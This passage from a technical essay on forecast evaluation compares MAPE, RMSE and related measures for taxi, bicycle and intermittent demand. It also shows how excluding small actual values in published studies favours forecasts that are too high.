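All these measures have a reasonable defence. The statistician was answering a different question from the one the evaluator scored, so the pessimist did not exploit a fault in MAE. Gneiting therefore asks evaluators either to announce the measure in advance or to name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and then use a measure that rewards it. If a competition uses several measures with different optimal forecasts, entrants should be able to submit a separate forecast for each. On this view, any measure is acceptable if forecasters know about it and it reflects how much errors harm the user.

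The second condition is hard for MAPE to meet. MAPE weights every error by 1/y, so an idle taxi in a region with one request counts 100 times as much as an idle taxi in a region with 100 requests, although both cost about the same in fuel and the driver's time.

Stock costs also usually accrue per unit, with one cost for each unsold item and another for each missed sale. If the two are equal, the total cost is proportional to the absolute error, and the median is the best order. Missed sales often cost more, which makes a larger order better. Nixtla, a company that makes forecasting software, compares orders of 80 and 100 units for the same product in its post *Stop forecasting the mean*. The order of 80 is better by MAE (16 against 24) and by mean squared error (480 against 880), but its expected cost is $400, against $300 for the order of 100. These figures imply a cost of $10 for each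 unsold unit and $40 for each missed sale.

With the same costs for idle taxis and missed requests, the region with a mean of 2 would work out as follows, assuming that taxis cannot come from neighbouring regions:

| Taxis sent | Expected cost per half-hour | Expected APE, non-zero actuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47 | 42% |
| 2 | $27 | 47% |
| 3 | $21 | 84% |

MAPE ranks the three choices in exactly the wrong order. Choosing by RMSE would lead to two taxis, which is better than one but still not the cheapest choice.

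The closest match to MAPE in transport is probably a service target. A city might want every district to have the same share of its requests served, however few there are, and the unserved share is missed requests divided by y. But this matches only MAPE's penalty for under-forecasts, and a dispatcher who minimised that alone would send too many taxis. MAPE favours low forecasts because of its penalty for over-forecasts, which is the surplus divided by y. That penalty could represent idle taxis per passenger, but a company that cares about idle time per passenger would normally divide the night's total idle time by its total passengers instead of averaging the ratios of separate half-hours.

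Percentage errors make more sense where people experience gains and losses in relative terms. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) gives the examples of financial returns and product prices, since customers may respond more to a relative change in price than to an absolute one. Tichy adds the example of national income forecasts used for policies that should work equally well in every country. For such policies, a 5% error for Tuvalu, with an economy of about $66 million, matters as much as a 5% error for the United States, with one of about $25 trillion. Both figures are far from zero, and chance alone does not produce large errors in them.

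Even without small counts, giving every unit equal weight affects which forecast scores better. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares predictions for areas of different sizes, using MAPE and a loss function that takes size into account. In the baseline, every area has an APE of 2 and the loss is 11.08. When all the errors shrink except the one for the smallest area, MAPE rises to 2.5 and the loss falls to 2.9. When the largest area becomes much less accurate and the others generally improve, MAPE falls slightly, to 1.97, and the loss rises to 18.19. MAPE would suit someone who is equally responsible to each area, while the loss function would suit someone who cares about accuracy for the bulk of the total.

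Where the cost is known, evaluators can also calculate it directly. *Error measures* recommends simulating the decisions that follow from each forecast, simplified where necessary, because a more accurate forecast has no value if it leads to the same plan. Forecasts of 1.2 and 1.4 requests get different scores under every measure discussed here, but a dispatcher who rounds to the nearest whole number sends one taxi in both cases.

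## Why RMSE and MAPE can rank models differently

In the five-sample example, model A has about half model B's RMSE but nearly three times its MAPE. Each ranking depends mainly on one sample. The table gives each sample's share of the summed squared errors, which determine RMSE, and of the summed APEs, which determine MAPE.

| Actual | A, squared error | A, APE | B, squared error | B, APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
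| 0 | 1% | none | 0% | none |
| 2 | 4% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 44% |
| 40 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| 200 | 91% | 4% | 92% | 22% |

The region with two requests accounts for 77% of A's summed APE but under 4% of its summed squared error. If A had forecast 2 there instead of 4, its MAPE would have been 7.5%, better than B's 11.25%, but its RMSE would have fallen only from 4.69 to 4.60. The RMSE ranking depends almost entirely on the region with 200 requests, where A misses by 10 and B by 20.

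### How volume affects RMSE

RMSE squares the errors, so one miss of 20 counts as much as 400 misses of 1. Unlike MAPE, RMSE does not divide each error by the actual value, so observations with high demand tend to count more because their errors tend to be larger.

How fast squared errors grow with demand depends on their cause. If requests follow a Poisson distribution and the forecast equals the true mean, λ, the expected squared error is the variance, which is also λ. A region with 100 times the demand then contributes 100 times the squared error. The squared error from misjudging the mean grows faster. A forecast that is 10% too high misses the mean by 0.1 × λ and adds 0.01 × λ² to the expected squared error, so the same percentage mistake adds 10,000 times as much in the busier region.

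A handful of large series can therefore largely determine a pooled RMSE. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) cites a re-examination of the first M-competition by the statistician Chris Chatfield. He found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little effect.

This weighting can be appropriate. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that the high-volume series may be the ones a business cares about most. But the weighting depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a shop's forecasts miss by one $500 television and by 500 cans of soup at $1 each. The soup error adds 250,000 times as much to the squared total as the television error if the shop counts units, but the same amount if it counts dollars. MAPE is the same in units and dollars, because the price multiplies both the error and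 the actual value.

### Ninety quiet regions and ten busy ones

Suppose that a city has 90 regions with a mean of 2 requests per half-hour and 10 with a mean of 200. Requests follow Poisson distributions, and a model forecasts the true mean everywhere. These are the expected totals for one half-hour:

| | 90 quiet regions | 10 busy regions | Share of quiet regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 180 | 2,000 | 8% |
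| Squared error | 180 | 2,000 | 8% |
| Absolute error | 97 | 113 | 46% |
| APE, non-zero actuals | 3,680% | 57% | 98% |

The first two rows are identical, so with these forecasts each region affects the pooled RMSE in proportion to its demand. But the ten regions with 92% of the requests have almost no effect on MAPE.

The pooled RMSE of 4.7 requests is not typical of either kind of region. RMSE is 1.4 in a quiet region and 14.1 in a busy one. If all the forecasts were 10% too high, the quiet regions' share of the total squared error would fall from 8% to 3%.

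Two more models, D and E, each make one mistake. D forecasts 3 instead of 2 in the quiet regions, and E forecasts 210 instead of 200 in the busy ones.

| Model | Quiet regions | Busy regions | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True means | 2 | 200 | 4.67 | 2.10 | 42.6% |
| D | 3 | 200 | 4.76 | 2.42 | 74.7% |
| E | 2 | 210 | 5.64 | 2.38 | 42.7% |

D's forecasts are 50% too high in nine tenths of the city, yet its RMSE is only 2% above that of the true means. Forecasting 203 instead of 200 in the ten busy regions would raise RMSE by the same amount. By MAPE, D is much worse than E, and E is almost as good as the true means.

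The two models over-forecast the city's total demand by similar amounts, 90 requests for D and 100 for E, and their MAEs are nearly equal. If an idle taxi costs as much as a missed request, and taxis stay in their regions, the cost is proportional to MAE, so the two models would cost the company nearly the same.

The same thing happens across the hours within one region. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* shows a seasonal series in which large misses at two peaks have about the same APE as a small miss at a low point. For electricity, the misses at the peaks could matter far more, because the peak may determine how much capacity a supplier needs.

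### RMSE for a single quiet region

An evaluator can calculate RMSE separately for a low-volume region. Forecasting the mean still gives the lowest expected RMSE there, however small the mean is, but its advantage can take a long time to show up in the data.

In a region with a mean of 2 requests per half-hour, one model forecasts the true mean and another forecasts 2.4, which is 20% too high. The second model has the lower RMSE on any day when the average actual exceeds 2.2, halfway between the two forecasts. Over 48 independent half-hours, that requires at least 106 requests when 96 are expected, which happens on about one day in six. If RMSE is calculated over a full week, the second model has the lower RMSE in about one week in 200. If its forecast were 2.1, only 5% too high, the evaluator would need 16 weeks of data to identify the better model as reliably.

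In a region with a mean of 200, a forecast of 240 is also 20% too high. Over a day, it would beat the true mean only if the region had more than 10,560 requests. The expected total is 9,600, so this would be nearly ten standard deviations above the mean. A day of data is therefore more than enough to reject a forecast that is 20% too high in this region.

### Two causes of disagreement

RMSE and MAPE rank D and E differently only because they give the regions different weights in the combined score. Within a busy region, D forecasts the true mean and scores better on both measures, while E scores better on both within a quiet region.

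The other cause is that different forecasts minimize MAPE and RMSE. If every region in the city had a mean of 2, a model that always forecast 1 would have a lower MAPE than one that always forecast 2 (42% against 47%) but a higher RMSE (1.73 against 1.41). The weighting of regions cannot explain the different rankings here, because every region has the same mean.

Evaluators can often identify the cause by grouping the series by past average volume and calculating both scores within each group. If RMSE and MAPE rank the same model first within each group but different models first overall, the disagreement comes from how they weight the groups. The evaluator then has to decide how much the low-volume series matter, which depends on how the forecasts will be used.

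If the measures disagree within a group, the models may be forecasting different quantities, such as a mean and a median. Comparing each model's average forecast with the average actual value would help to show this. The measures can also disagree when one model is usually close but occasionally very wrong, because RMSE squares the errors, which magnifies the few large ones.

Five samples are too few for such a check. All of A's forecasts are too high and none of B's are. That could mean that B forecasts something below the mean, that A overestimates demand, or that the whole city was unusually quiet in that half-hour.

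Differences in training can produce the second kind of disagreement. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* criticises papers that compare models by MAE after training only their own model on absolute errors and its competitors on squared errors. The new model learns to forecast something like the median, and the others something like the mean. The new model can therefore have a lower MAE without having learned more about demand, and could have a higher RMSE than the same competitors.

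### TimesFM-3 on intermittent demand

*Foundation or Formula?* reports one case, on one of its two seasonal processes, where the best model under MAPE differs from the best under scaled MAE, but that result comes from combining series of different lengths. The intermittent process gives clearer evidence that a ranking can depend on the measure, although MAPE is undefined there. The researchers scored the forecasts by scaled MAE and scaled RMSE, which divide a model's error on a series by the error of a simple rule on the same series' past.

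In the main comparison of six methods, TimesFM-3 ranked first by scaled MAE and fifth by scaled RMSE at all four series lengths. All 800 series have the same expected demand, so differences in volume do not explain why the two rankings differ.

The model predicts nine quantiles of possible demand and uses the middle one, the median, as its forecast. The researchers also tried using the average of the nine quantiles, which estimates the mean, and scored two very simple forecasts. The ranges cover the four series lengths.

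| Forecast | Scaled MAE | Scaled RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Average of the series' past | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

The two TimesFM-3 rows come from the same predictions. When the average was used instead of the median, the model matched the best methods on scaled RMSE but lost its lead on scaled MAE. Neither version was clearly better than the simple forecast of the same kind. A forecast of zero had the lowest scaled MAE at every length, and the researchers note that the median forecasts imply persistent stock shortages.

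MAPE would favour a third forecast if the evaluator skipped the zeros. In this process, demand occurs in 30% of periods and its size is 1 plus a Poisson number with a mean of 4, so average demand is 1.5 units per period. The expected scores of three constant forecasts are:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE, zeros skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.11 | 2.54 | 65% |
| 4 | 3.31 | 3.56 | 37% |

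Each of the three forecasts is best by one measure. The forecast of 4 has the lowest MAPE because an evaluator who skips the zeros scores only the periods with sales. It is nearly three times the average demand and has the highest MAE and RMSE of the three.

### Taxi and bicycle models in New York and Seoul

Reversals on real data are often smaller and harder to explain. In *Demand Forecasting from Spatiotemporal Data with Graph Networks and Temporal-Guided Embedding*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) introduced TGNet, a neural network that predicts half-hourly demand from recent counts in each region and its neighbours. They tested it on taxi and bicycle data from New York and taxi data from Seoul, leaving out every sample with actual demand below 11. Their results therefore exclude the very large percentage errors that come from one or two requests.

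On the Seoul data, the full model and a simpler variant swap places:

| Model | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler variant | 25.96 | 35.67% |
| TGNet | 25.35 | 35.72% |

TGNet's RMSE is 2.3% lower, but its MAPE is 0.05 percentage points higher. Both figures are averages over ten training runs, and Lee and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. Their significance tests compare models only with STDN, an earlier network they could not train on the Seoul data. The MAPE difference is small enough to be due to chance. The results are good evidence that TGNet's additions left MAPE about the same, but not that they made it worse.

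The main addition appears to be data on where taxis recently dropped off passengers. Lee and colleagues suggest that such data help predict surges, since a crowd that arrives somewhere may later want taxis home. Better forecasts of a few large surges would lower RMSE much more than MAPE, which would fit the result.

However, the same split appears when the evaluation covers only unusually high actual values, those above a region's top-5% threshold for similar times. On these samples, TGNet has a lower RMSE than the simpler variant (28.19 against 28.96) but a higher MAPE (47.16% against 46.78%). The additions therefore did not improve every forecast of a surge, though they may have helped most with the largest surges.

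Reversals are also uncommon in the paper's main results. RMSE and MAPE disagree in four of the 66 comparisons between pairs of models on the same data, and two of these disagreements affect first place. One is the swap between TGNet and its simpler variant on the Seoul data. The other is on the New York bicycle data, where TGNet has the lowest RMSE (8.84, against 8.85 for STDN) but STDN has the lowest MAPE (21.84%, against 21.92%). On the New York taxi data, both measures put all eight models in the same order.

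Much of this agreement comes from comparisons between models of very different quality. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, ranks last by both measures on all three data sets. Its RMSE on the New York taxi data is 36.53, while the other models score between 22.75 and 26.23. A researcher choosing between two versions of the same model usually has a much smaller difference to judge.

### Prediction errors and bus trips in Copenhagen

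When two scores rank models differently, an evaluator could check which one better predicts the consequences of the errors. *On the quality requirements of demand prediction for dynamic public transport* (Peled, Lee and colleagues, 2020) did this for a simulated bus fleet in which some buses could change routes every hour according to predicted demand.

They used travel-card data on trips between the six busiest stations in greater Copenhagen. The data contain 2.15 million trips over nearly two years, an average of about four per hour for each of the 30 origin-destination pairs. The researchers simulated predictions, rather than training forecasting models, by adding random errors to the actual counts for 100 hours. They used six kinds of error, all with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. An optimiser chose the bus routes from these noisy predictions, after changing any negative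 ones to zero. The researchers then calculated how many minutes passengers lost compared with routes chosen from perfect predictions.

One of the study's two scores is called MAPE, but it divides every error by the average of all the actuals, so it is a rescaled MAE and small actuals do not inflate it. The other score is RMSE divided by the same average. The study therefore compares absolute errors with squared errors and does not test ordinary MAPE.

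The two scores differ most on errors from a Weibull distribution, which in most of the simulations consist of many small under-predictions and a few very large over-predictions. These errors rank second best of the six kinds by absolute error and worst by squared error. Squared error was the better match for the minutes passengers lost. Passengers mostly lost more time with Weibull errors than with normally distributed errors, despite the Weibull errors' lower absolute error. Peled and colleagues conclude that even a few very large errors can strongly affect such a fleet.

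The direction of the errors may explain part of the result. Peled and colleagues also tested the mirror image of the Weibull errors, with a few very large under-predictions, and passengers lost less time with it than with any other kind of error. The two kinds had errors of the same sizes until the optimiser removed negative predictions. After that, no under-prediction could be larger than the actual value, so the mirror image had smaller errors by both scores. They found that the minutes lost corresponded well to the direction of the large errors, which neither score measures.

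The differences were also modest. The largest average loss was 1.3 minutes per passenger, on trips that averaged 11 to 20 minutes depending on the fleet. The study gives some support for using squared errors when planning flexible bus routes. They could be less suitable for a shop, where a large miss may cost no more per unit than a small one.

### How often the choice matters

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* provides the main evidence that the choice of measure matters little. Its large empirical study found only small discrepancies between measures. Measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors, agreed most closely.

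The study judged methods by their average rank, presumably averaged across series. This would remove one of the two causes of disagreement, because every series counts equally whatever its volume. In the city with 90 quiet regions, given enough data, E would rank first in the quiet regions and D in the busy ones. E's average rank would be 1.1 and D's 1.9 under both RMSE and MAPE. When the evaluator pools the samples instead, RMSE and MAPE rank the two models in opposite orders.

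Average ranks don't show how much the methods' errors differ. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that a method can rank first by being slightly better on almost every series, even if it is drastically worse on one.

The finding also does not distinguish intermittent series from others. Ordinary MAPE cannot rank methods on intermittent series unless the evaluator drops samples or changes the formula. If the two metrics ranked methods similarly on series without zeros, that would be reassuring for national electricity demand but would be little evidence of agreement for spare parts. Both causes of disagreement still apply to a pooled score over low-volume series.

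*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) uses simple artificial data to test whether existing error measures rank forecasters in the order required by an axiom. It finds almost all of them unreliable and recommends none. That verdict depends on accepting the axiom. On average, squared error ranks a forecast of the true mean first, so a wrong ranking must come from either too few samples or a different idea of the best forecast.

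Forecasters also disagree about whether to report several measures. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* cites Stephan Kolassa's advice against applying different measures to the same point forecasts, because the best forecast differs from one measure to another. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends using several measures to check that forecasts also perform well on measures they weren't optimised for.

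The check is useful when one model wins by every measure, because the decision then doesn't depend on the choice of measure. A model that wins by only one measure may have forecast a different quantity, as the TimesFM-3 results show. If a model predicts a whole distribution, the evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring its median with MAE and its mean with RMSE.

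## How and why evaluations exclude small values

When Lee and colleagues computed RMSE and MAPE for TGNet and its competitors, they left out every half-hour in which a region had fewer than 11 requests or bike rentals. An *exclusion threshold* like this, written c, limits the score to samples whose actual value is at least c. Its obvious purpose is to stop small actual values from inflating MAPE, but Lee and colleagues also applied it to RMSE. Other evaluators exclude only zeros, drop whole series, or report MAPE only for data with no values near zero.

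### Forms of exclusion

A threshold on the actual value can include some forecasts and exclude identical ones. If the number of requests per half-hour in a region follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, a forecaster who knows this might predict 10 every time. With c = 10, the evaluator scores the half-hours with ten or more requests and ignores the other 46%. This is *selection by actual*, because the choice of samples depends on values unknown at the time of the forecast.

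The mildest version excludes only zeros, which is equivalent to c = 1 for counts. Ordinary MAPE requires at least this exclusion because it is undefined when the actual value is zero. *STGAtt* (2025), which introduces a neural network for road traffic, also excludes zeros from MAE and RMSE.

*Selection by prior volume* uses only information from before the forecast. *AMBIT* (2025), which predicts trips between pairs of zones, evaluates only the 7,415 pairs that had at least 200 trips in the training period. The score includes quiet hours for these pairs but excludes quieter pairs entirely. The paper acknowledges that this biases the task towards busier pairs. It also notes that the selection affects models that distribute a fixed total of trips, because they assign some trips to pairs outside the evaluation.

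*A Grid-Based Framework for E-Scooter Demand Representation and Temporal Input Design* (2026) similarly scores only the grid cells inside an "activity mask" of Austin, Texas. The mask does not change over time, so it keeps an active cell even when demand there is low.

An evaluator can also keep all the data and limit which series a measure is applied to. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests forecasting models on newly published data, ranging from bicycles available in New York to earthquake counts. It reports MAPE only for series whose values stay "bounded away from zero" and relies on squared errors elsewhere. It marks undefined scores as unavailable instead of substituting a number. The paper does not specify how far from zero a series must stay, and its average ranks by MAPE and by RMSE may cover different sets of series.

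### Thresholds of 5, 10 and 11

The threshold in ride-hailing research goes back at least to the 2018 study of Guangzhou by Yao and colleagues, who left out samples with fewer than 10 requests. They called this a common practice in industry, explaining that "people do not care about such low-demand scenarios". They report an average demand of about 45 requests for their test days, compared with 15.6 across all regions and half-hours, so they probably dropped about two thirds of the samples or more.

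They may also have dropped them from training. They trained their model to minimise a combination of squared errors and squared percentage errors, and the percentage error is undefined for a half-hour without requests.

A year later, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Contextualized Spatial-Temporal Network for Taxi Origin-Destination Demand Prediction*, cited that study but used a threshold of 5. They predicted taxi trips within Manhattan, from each of 75 regions and between each pair of regions. Lee and colleagues (2019) set the threshold at 11 and said they were following earlier work to make the comparison fair. *A Lightweight and Accurate Spatial-Temporal Transformer for Traffic Forecasting* (2022) excludes regions with an inflow or outflow below 10, again citing common practice in industry and earlier papers.

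These thresholds are similar in size but very different relative to the data, so the table compares each one with the average actual value before exclusion. The two Manhattan averages are calculated from the 132 million trips in the 2014 data.

| Data | Threshold | Average per half-hour | Threshold / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan taxis, by region | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| New York taxis, by region | 11 | 38.8 | 0.28 |
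| Guangzhou requests, by region | 10 | 15.6 | 0.64 |
| New York bicycles, by region | 11 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Manhattan taxis, by pair of regions | 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

For taxis leaving a Manhattan region, a threshold of 5 removes only unusually quiet places and times. For trips between two regions, the same threshold is almost four times the average, so it removes typical values. None of these papers derives its threshold from the data or from a cost.

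The threshold may not have affected every score in the Manhattan results, although Liu, Qiu and colleagues describe the exclusion as applying to the whole evaluation. They report a MAPE of 27.37% and an RMSE of 1.32 trips for their model's predictions between pairs of regions. If every actual value is at least 5, a MAPE of 27.37% requires a mean absolute error (MAE) of at least 5 × 0.2737 = 1.37 trips. RMSE is never below MAE on the same samples, so an RMSE of 1.32 is impossible on those samples. The same contradiction appears for seven of the nine methods they compare. They must have calculated RMSE differently, perhaps over all the pairs.

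### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still exclude small values, and some describe the rule less precisely than Yao and colleagues did. *UniST-Pred* (2026) removes "zero and near-zero values" from MAPE but does not state a threshold. It uses New York taxi data from the same two months as Lee and colleagues, and both papers test ARIMA. ARIMA's MAPE is 28.5% in Lee and colleagues' paper, which uses the threshold of 11, and 45.3% in *UniST-Pred*. The experiments may also differ in other ways, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the threshold. Even with near-zero values removed, two of the neural networks in *UniST-Pred* have MAPEs of 122% and 170%.

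*Deformable Dynamic Convolution for Accurate yet Efficient Spatio-Temporal Traffic Prediction* (Jin, Kim and Kim, 2025) gives the ordinary formula for MAPE but no rule for zeros. Two of the paper's four data sets appear to be the New York taxi and bicycle data that Lee and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues report that the median actual value in both is 0, so ordinary MAPE is undefined for at least half of the samples. The software must have skipped or altered those samples.

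Other recent work avoids the problem by using WAPE, the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actuals, which it calls WMAPE. In *RideBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare more than 30 forecasting methods on half-hourly ride-hailing data from 200 areas. They report WMAPE, MAE and RMSE, and set no minimum demand. Several of them work at Didi, where members of the 2018 team were interns, so the "common practice used in industry" is evidently not required there. However, Lin and colleagues describe the 200 areas only as "representative", and may already have left out quiet ones when choosing them.

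*Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* (2026) also uses WMAPE for bicycle trips near stations in Shanghai. For one comparison, it follows an earlier study's protocol, which counts every bicycle record and covers the full day, including the night.

### Unstable percentages

The strongest reason for a threshold is that MAPE divides each error by the actual value. With c = 10, an error of one request has an APE of at most 10%, compared with 100% when the actual is 1, so a few quiet half-hours can no longer determine the ranking. Large errors can still produce large percentages. ARIMA has a MAPE of 56% in Seoul even after Lee and colleagues exclude all values below 11.

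RMSE does not divide by the actual value, so small values need not be excluded from it. An evaluator concerned about unstable ratios can exclude small values from MAPE alone, as *UniST-Pred* does, and calculate RMSE on all values.

Lee and colleagues say they report both MAPE and RMSE because MAPE is sensitive to small actual values and RMSE to large ones. However, excluding small values removes the low-volume samples from both scores.

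### Errors that are mostly chance

Even a perfectly informed forecaster would make some errors, and grading models on these can seem pointless. One day of data from one quiet region is weak evidence of which forecast is better. With a mean of 2 requests, a forecast that is 20% too high has a lower RMSE than the true mean on about one day in six.

But evaluations usually cover many quiet regions. With 90 of them, a day contains 4,320 samples and an expected 8,640 requests. The forecast that is 20% too high would score better only if more than 9,504 requests arrived. If the regions are independent, that is more than nine standard deviations above the expected total. Real regions share weather and holidays, so the evidence is weaker than this, but the quiet regions together can still reveal a systematic error that would be undetectable in any one of them.

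Part of the error on small counts also comes from what the model does not know. In the Shanghai comparison, the study's own method has a WMAPE of 28.7% for arrivals in 15-minute intervals and 18.1% in hourly ones. If the errors were independent and due only to chance, combining four intervals would halve the percentage, to about 14%. The actual improvement is smaller, so better models could probably still reduce some of the remaining error. (The hourly forecasts also look further ahead, which may explain part of the difference.)

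### Zeros that do not measure demand

A recorded zero can be a missing measurement. *STGAtt* excludes zeros for this reason, since a traffic flow of zero often means a road closure or a system error. If a sensor was off, a forecast of 300 vehicles may have been right, and scoring it against zero would add a large false error to RMSE as well as MAPE. This is a better reason to exclude data from RMSE than any argument about ratios.

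Removing faulty records is justified, but a zero can also mean that a road or region was empty. *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026) looks for runs of zeros instead of single ones. Treating every zero as invalid flags 19.6% of the ten-minute readings from 70 roadside devices. Requiring a run of 20 zeros, which lasts more than three hours, still flags 16.1%. Most of the zeros therefore come in long runs, as one would expect from equipment failures, although a quiet road at night could produce the same pattern.

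How strongly a zero suggests a fault depends on the series' usual volume. If requests follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20 per half-hour, the probability of a half-hour with no requests is about two in a billion, so even one zero suggests a fault. If the mean is 0.3, the probability of three hours with no requests is 17%. A single rule for all series would either miss faults in the busy ones or discard real observations from the quiet ones.

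Retail data have a similar problem, because a product can record zero sales when the shelf is empty. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026), a study of how prices affect retail demand, removes rows with zero sales before fitting its model, which needs the logarithm of sales. It states that the results therefore do not describe zero sales, stockouts or whether a shop carried the product. A forecast evaluator with stock records could exclude only the days when the shelf was empty and keep the days when the product was available but did not sell.

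Some zeros are correct but uninformative. *Dynamic Spatial-Temporal Representation Learning for Traffic Flow Prediction* (2019) notes that parts of the New York grid are water, where the flow is always zero, and that these cells may lower the average error. If half the cells were water and every model correctly forecast zero there, including them would halve MAE and lower RMSE by 29% without changing the models' ranking. Evaluators can identify these cells in advance from a map, so they can remove them without applying a threshold to the actual value.

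### Comparability with earlier papers

A new paper can compare its results with published scores only if it calculates them in the same way. This is a fair reason to repeat a threshold, and the first one Lee and colleagues give. However, their rule excludes samples with exactly 10 requests, which the 2018 rule includes.

Scores may not be comparable even when two studies follow the same protocol. The Shanghai study recalculated a simple historical average under the earlier study's protocol and obtained a WMAPE of 43% for 15-minute intervals, compared with the published 50%. The two studies used different numbers of stations, 336 and 388, which could explain some of the difference. Rerunning the competing models on the same samples is more reliable than using previously published scores, and it lets researchers report an unfiltered score alongside the traditional one.

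### Whether low demand matters

Yao and colleagues claim that people do not care about low demand, but they offer no survey, cost estimate or reference to support this. Liu, Qiu and colleagues write that low demand is "always ignorable in real-world applications" and cite Yao and colleagues for the filter. Lee and colleagues cite the same study and a later one by the same lead author. The later papers repeat the claim without adding evidence for it.

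The claim still has some weight as testimony, because several members of the 2018 team worked at Didi, and all five people behind TGNet worked on it at Kakao Brain or Kakao Mobility, which belong to a Korean technology group that runs a ride-hailing service. They may well have seen companies ignore small counts, but they do not say what decision the companies were making when they did so. The decision matters because a planner choosing where to add 100 drivers could reasonably disregard a region with two requests, but a dispatcher deciding whether to leave a single car there would need to count them.

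Liu, Qiu and colleagues give a more careful argument for reporting separate scores for the 20 busiest regions of Manhattan. Those regions have about 70% of the demand, and taxi companies may give them priority. The researchers chose these 20 using the training data and also published results for all 75 regions. *UniST-Pred* also reports busy and quiet locations separately and calls the busy ones "often the most operationally important". Neither paper measures the consequences of errors in the two groups.

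The quiet regions can matter in total even if each is unimportant. Suppose 100 of Guangzhou's 400 regions averaged 5 requests per half-hour. They would account for 24,000 requests a day, or 8% of the city's total, but nearly all of their half-hourly counts would fall below a threshold of 10. Dividing the same demand more finely pushes more of it below the threshold, as the Manhattan pairs show, without making any passenger less important.

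Some researchers treat accuracy in quiet periods as a goal in itself. *Spatio-temporal Prediction of Fine-Grained Origin-Destination Matrices with Applications in Ridesharing* finds that its model improves most on an earlier one during the sparse hours between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., and presents this as a practical advantage for controlling costs throughout the day. Liu, Qiu and colleagues themselves begin by complaining that poor forecasts send too many taxis to busy areas and very few to remote ones. An evaluation that excludes low demand cannot show whether a model corrects this imbalance.

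The claim is wrong for spare parts. All 5,000 Royal Air Force series are intermittent, and an aircraft may be unable to fly because it lacks a part that the air force orders only twice a year. Dropping small actuals from such data would remove the demand that the forecasts are meant to help meet.

Excluding small actual values can be a problem even for a company that does not need accuracy at low volume, because it must act on the forecast before it knows the actual value. If a model predicts 20 requests and 3 arrive, the company has already sent taxis for 20. An evaluation that excludes actual values below 10 leaves this expensive mistake out of both MAPE and RMSE, which favors models that forecast too high.

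## Why selection by the actual value favours forecasts that are too high

An evaluation that excludes actual values below 10 drops a forecast of 20 when 3 requests arrive, but keeps a forecast of 3 when 20 arrive. In most of the excluded samples, demand was lower than forecast, so excluding them removes more over-forecasts than under-forecasts. Raising forecasts above expected demand can then improve a model's score.

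### The threshold as a weight

An exclusion threshold c gives a weight of 0 to every sample with an actual value below c and a weight of 1 to all the others. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that, unlike an excluded sample, a sample with a weight of 0 still counts towards the number of samples in the average. This does not affect the ranking of models, because it changes all their scores by the same factor. If 600 of 1,000 samples reach the threshold, every model's weighted mean squared error is 0.6 times its mean squared error after exclusion.

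The theorem on weighted scores therefore applies. On the remaining samples, squared error rewards the mean of only those outcomes that reach c, and absolute error rewards their median. For squared error with any weight w, Gneiting gives the optimal forecast as

E[Y × w(Y)] / E[w(Y)]

where Y is the actual value, still unknown when the forecaster predicts it, and E stands for the expected value. For Poisson demand with a threshold, this simplifies because k × P(k) = λ × P(k − 1):

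optimal forecast = λ × P(Y ≥ c − 1) / P(Y ≥ c)

Suppose the actual values, Y, follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the evaluation excludes values below c. The forecast that minimises expected RMSE is then λ × P(Y ≥ c − 1) / P(Y ≥ c). The probability in the numerator covers one more outcome than the one in the denominator, so the optimal forecast is always above λ. If λ and c are both 10, the two probabilities are 0.667 and 0.542, and the optimal forecast is 12.3.

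### Optimal forecasts with a threshold of 10

The table gives the optimal forecasts for a forecaster who knows λ. Without exclusion, the RMSE-optimal forecast would be λ itself.

| Mean λ | Half-hours scored | RMSE-optimal | MAE-optimal | MAPE-optimal | MAPE-optimal without exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005% | 10.2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 10.7 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 54% | 12.3 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
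| 15 | 93% | 15.5 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 20.06 | 20 | 19 | 19 |

In a region with a mean of 10, a forecaster who always predicts 12.3 has an RMSE of 2.16 on the scored half-hours, compared with 3.16 for one who always predicts the true mean. Over all half-hours, the RMSE is 3.91 for the forecast of 12.3 and 3.16 for the true mean. Any constant forecast between 10 and 14.6 has a lower RMSE than the true mean on the scored half-hours, so a forecast could be up to 46% too high and still score better. In a region with a mean of 20, only forecasts between 20 and 20.12 have this advantage.

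If a region's mean is far below the threshold, the optimal forecast is close to the threshold itself. Such regions supply few of the scored samples and have little influence on the pooled score. But in a region with a mean of 5, only the 3% of half-hours that reach 10 are scored, so a forecast of 10.7 is not penalised in the other 97%.

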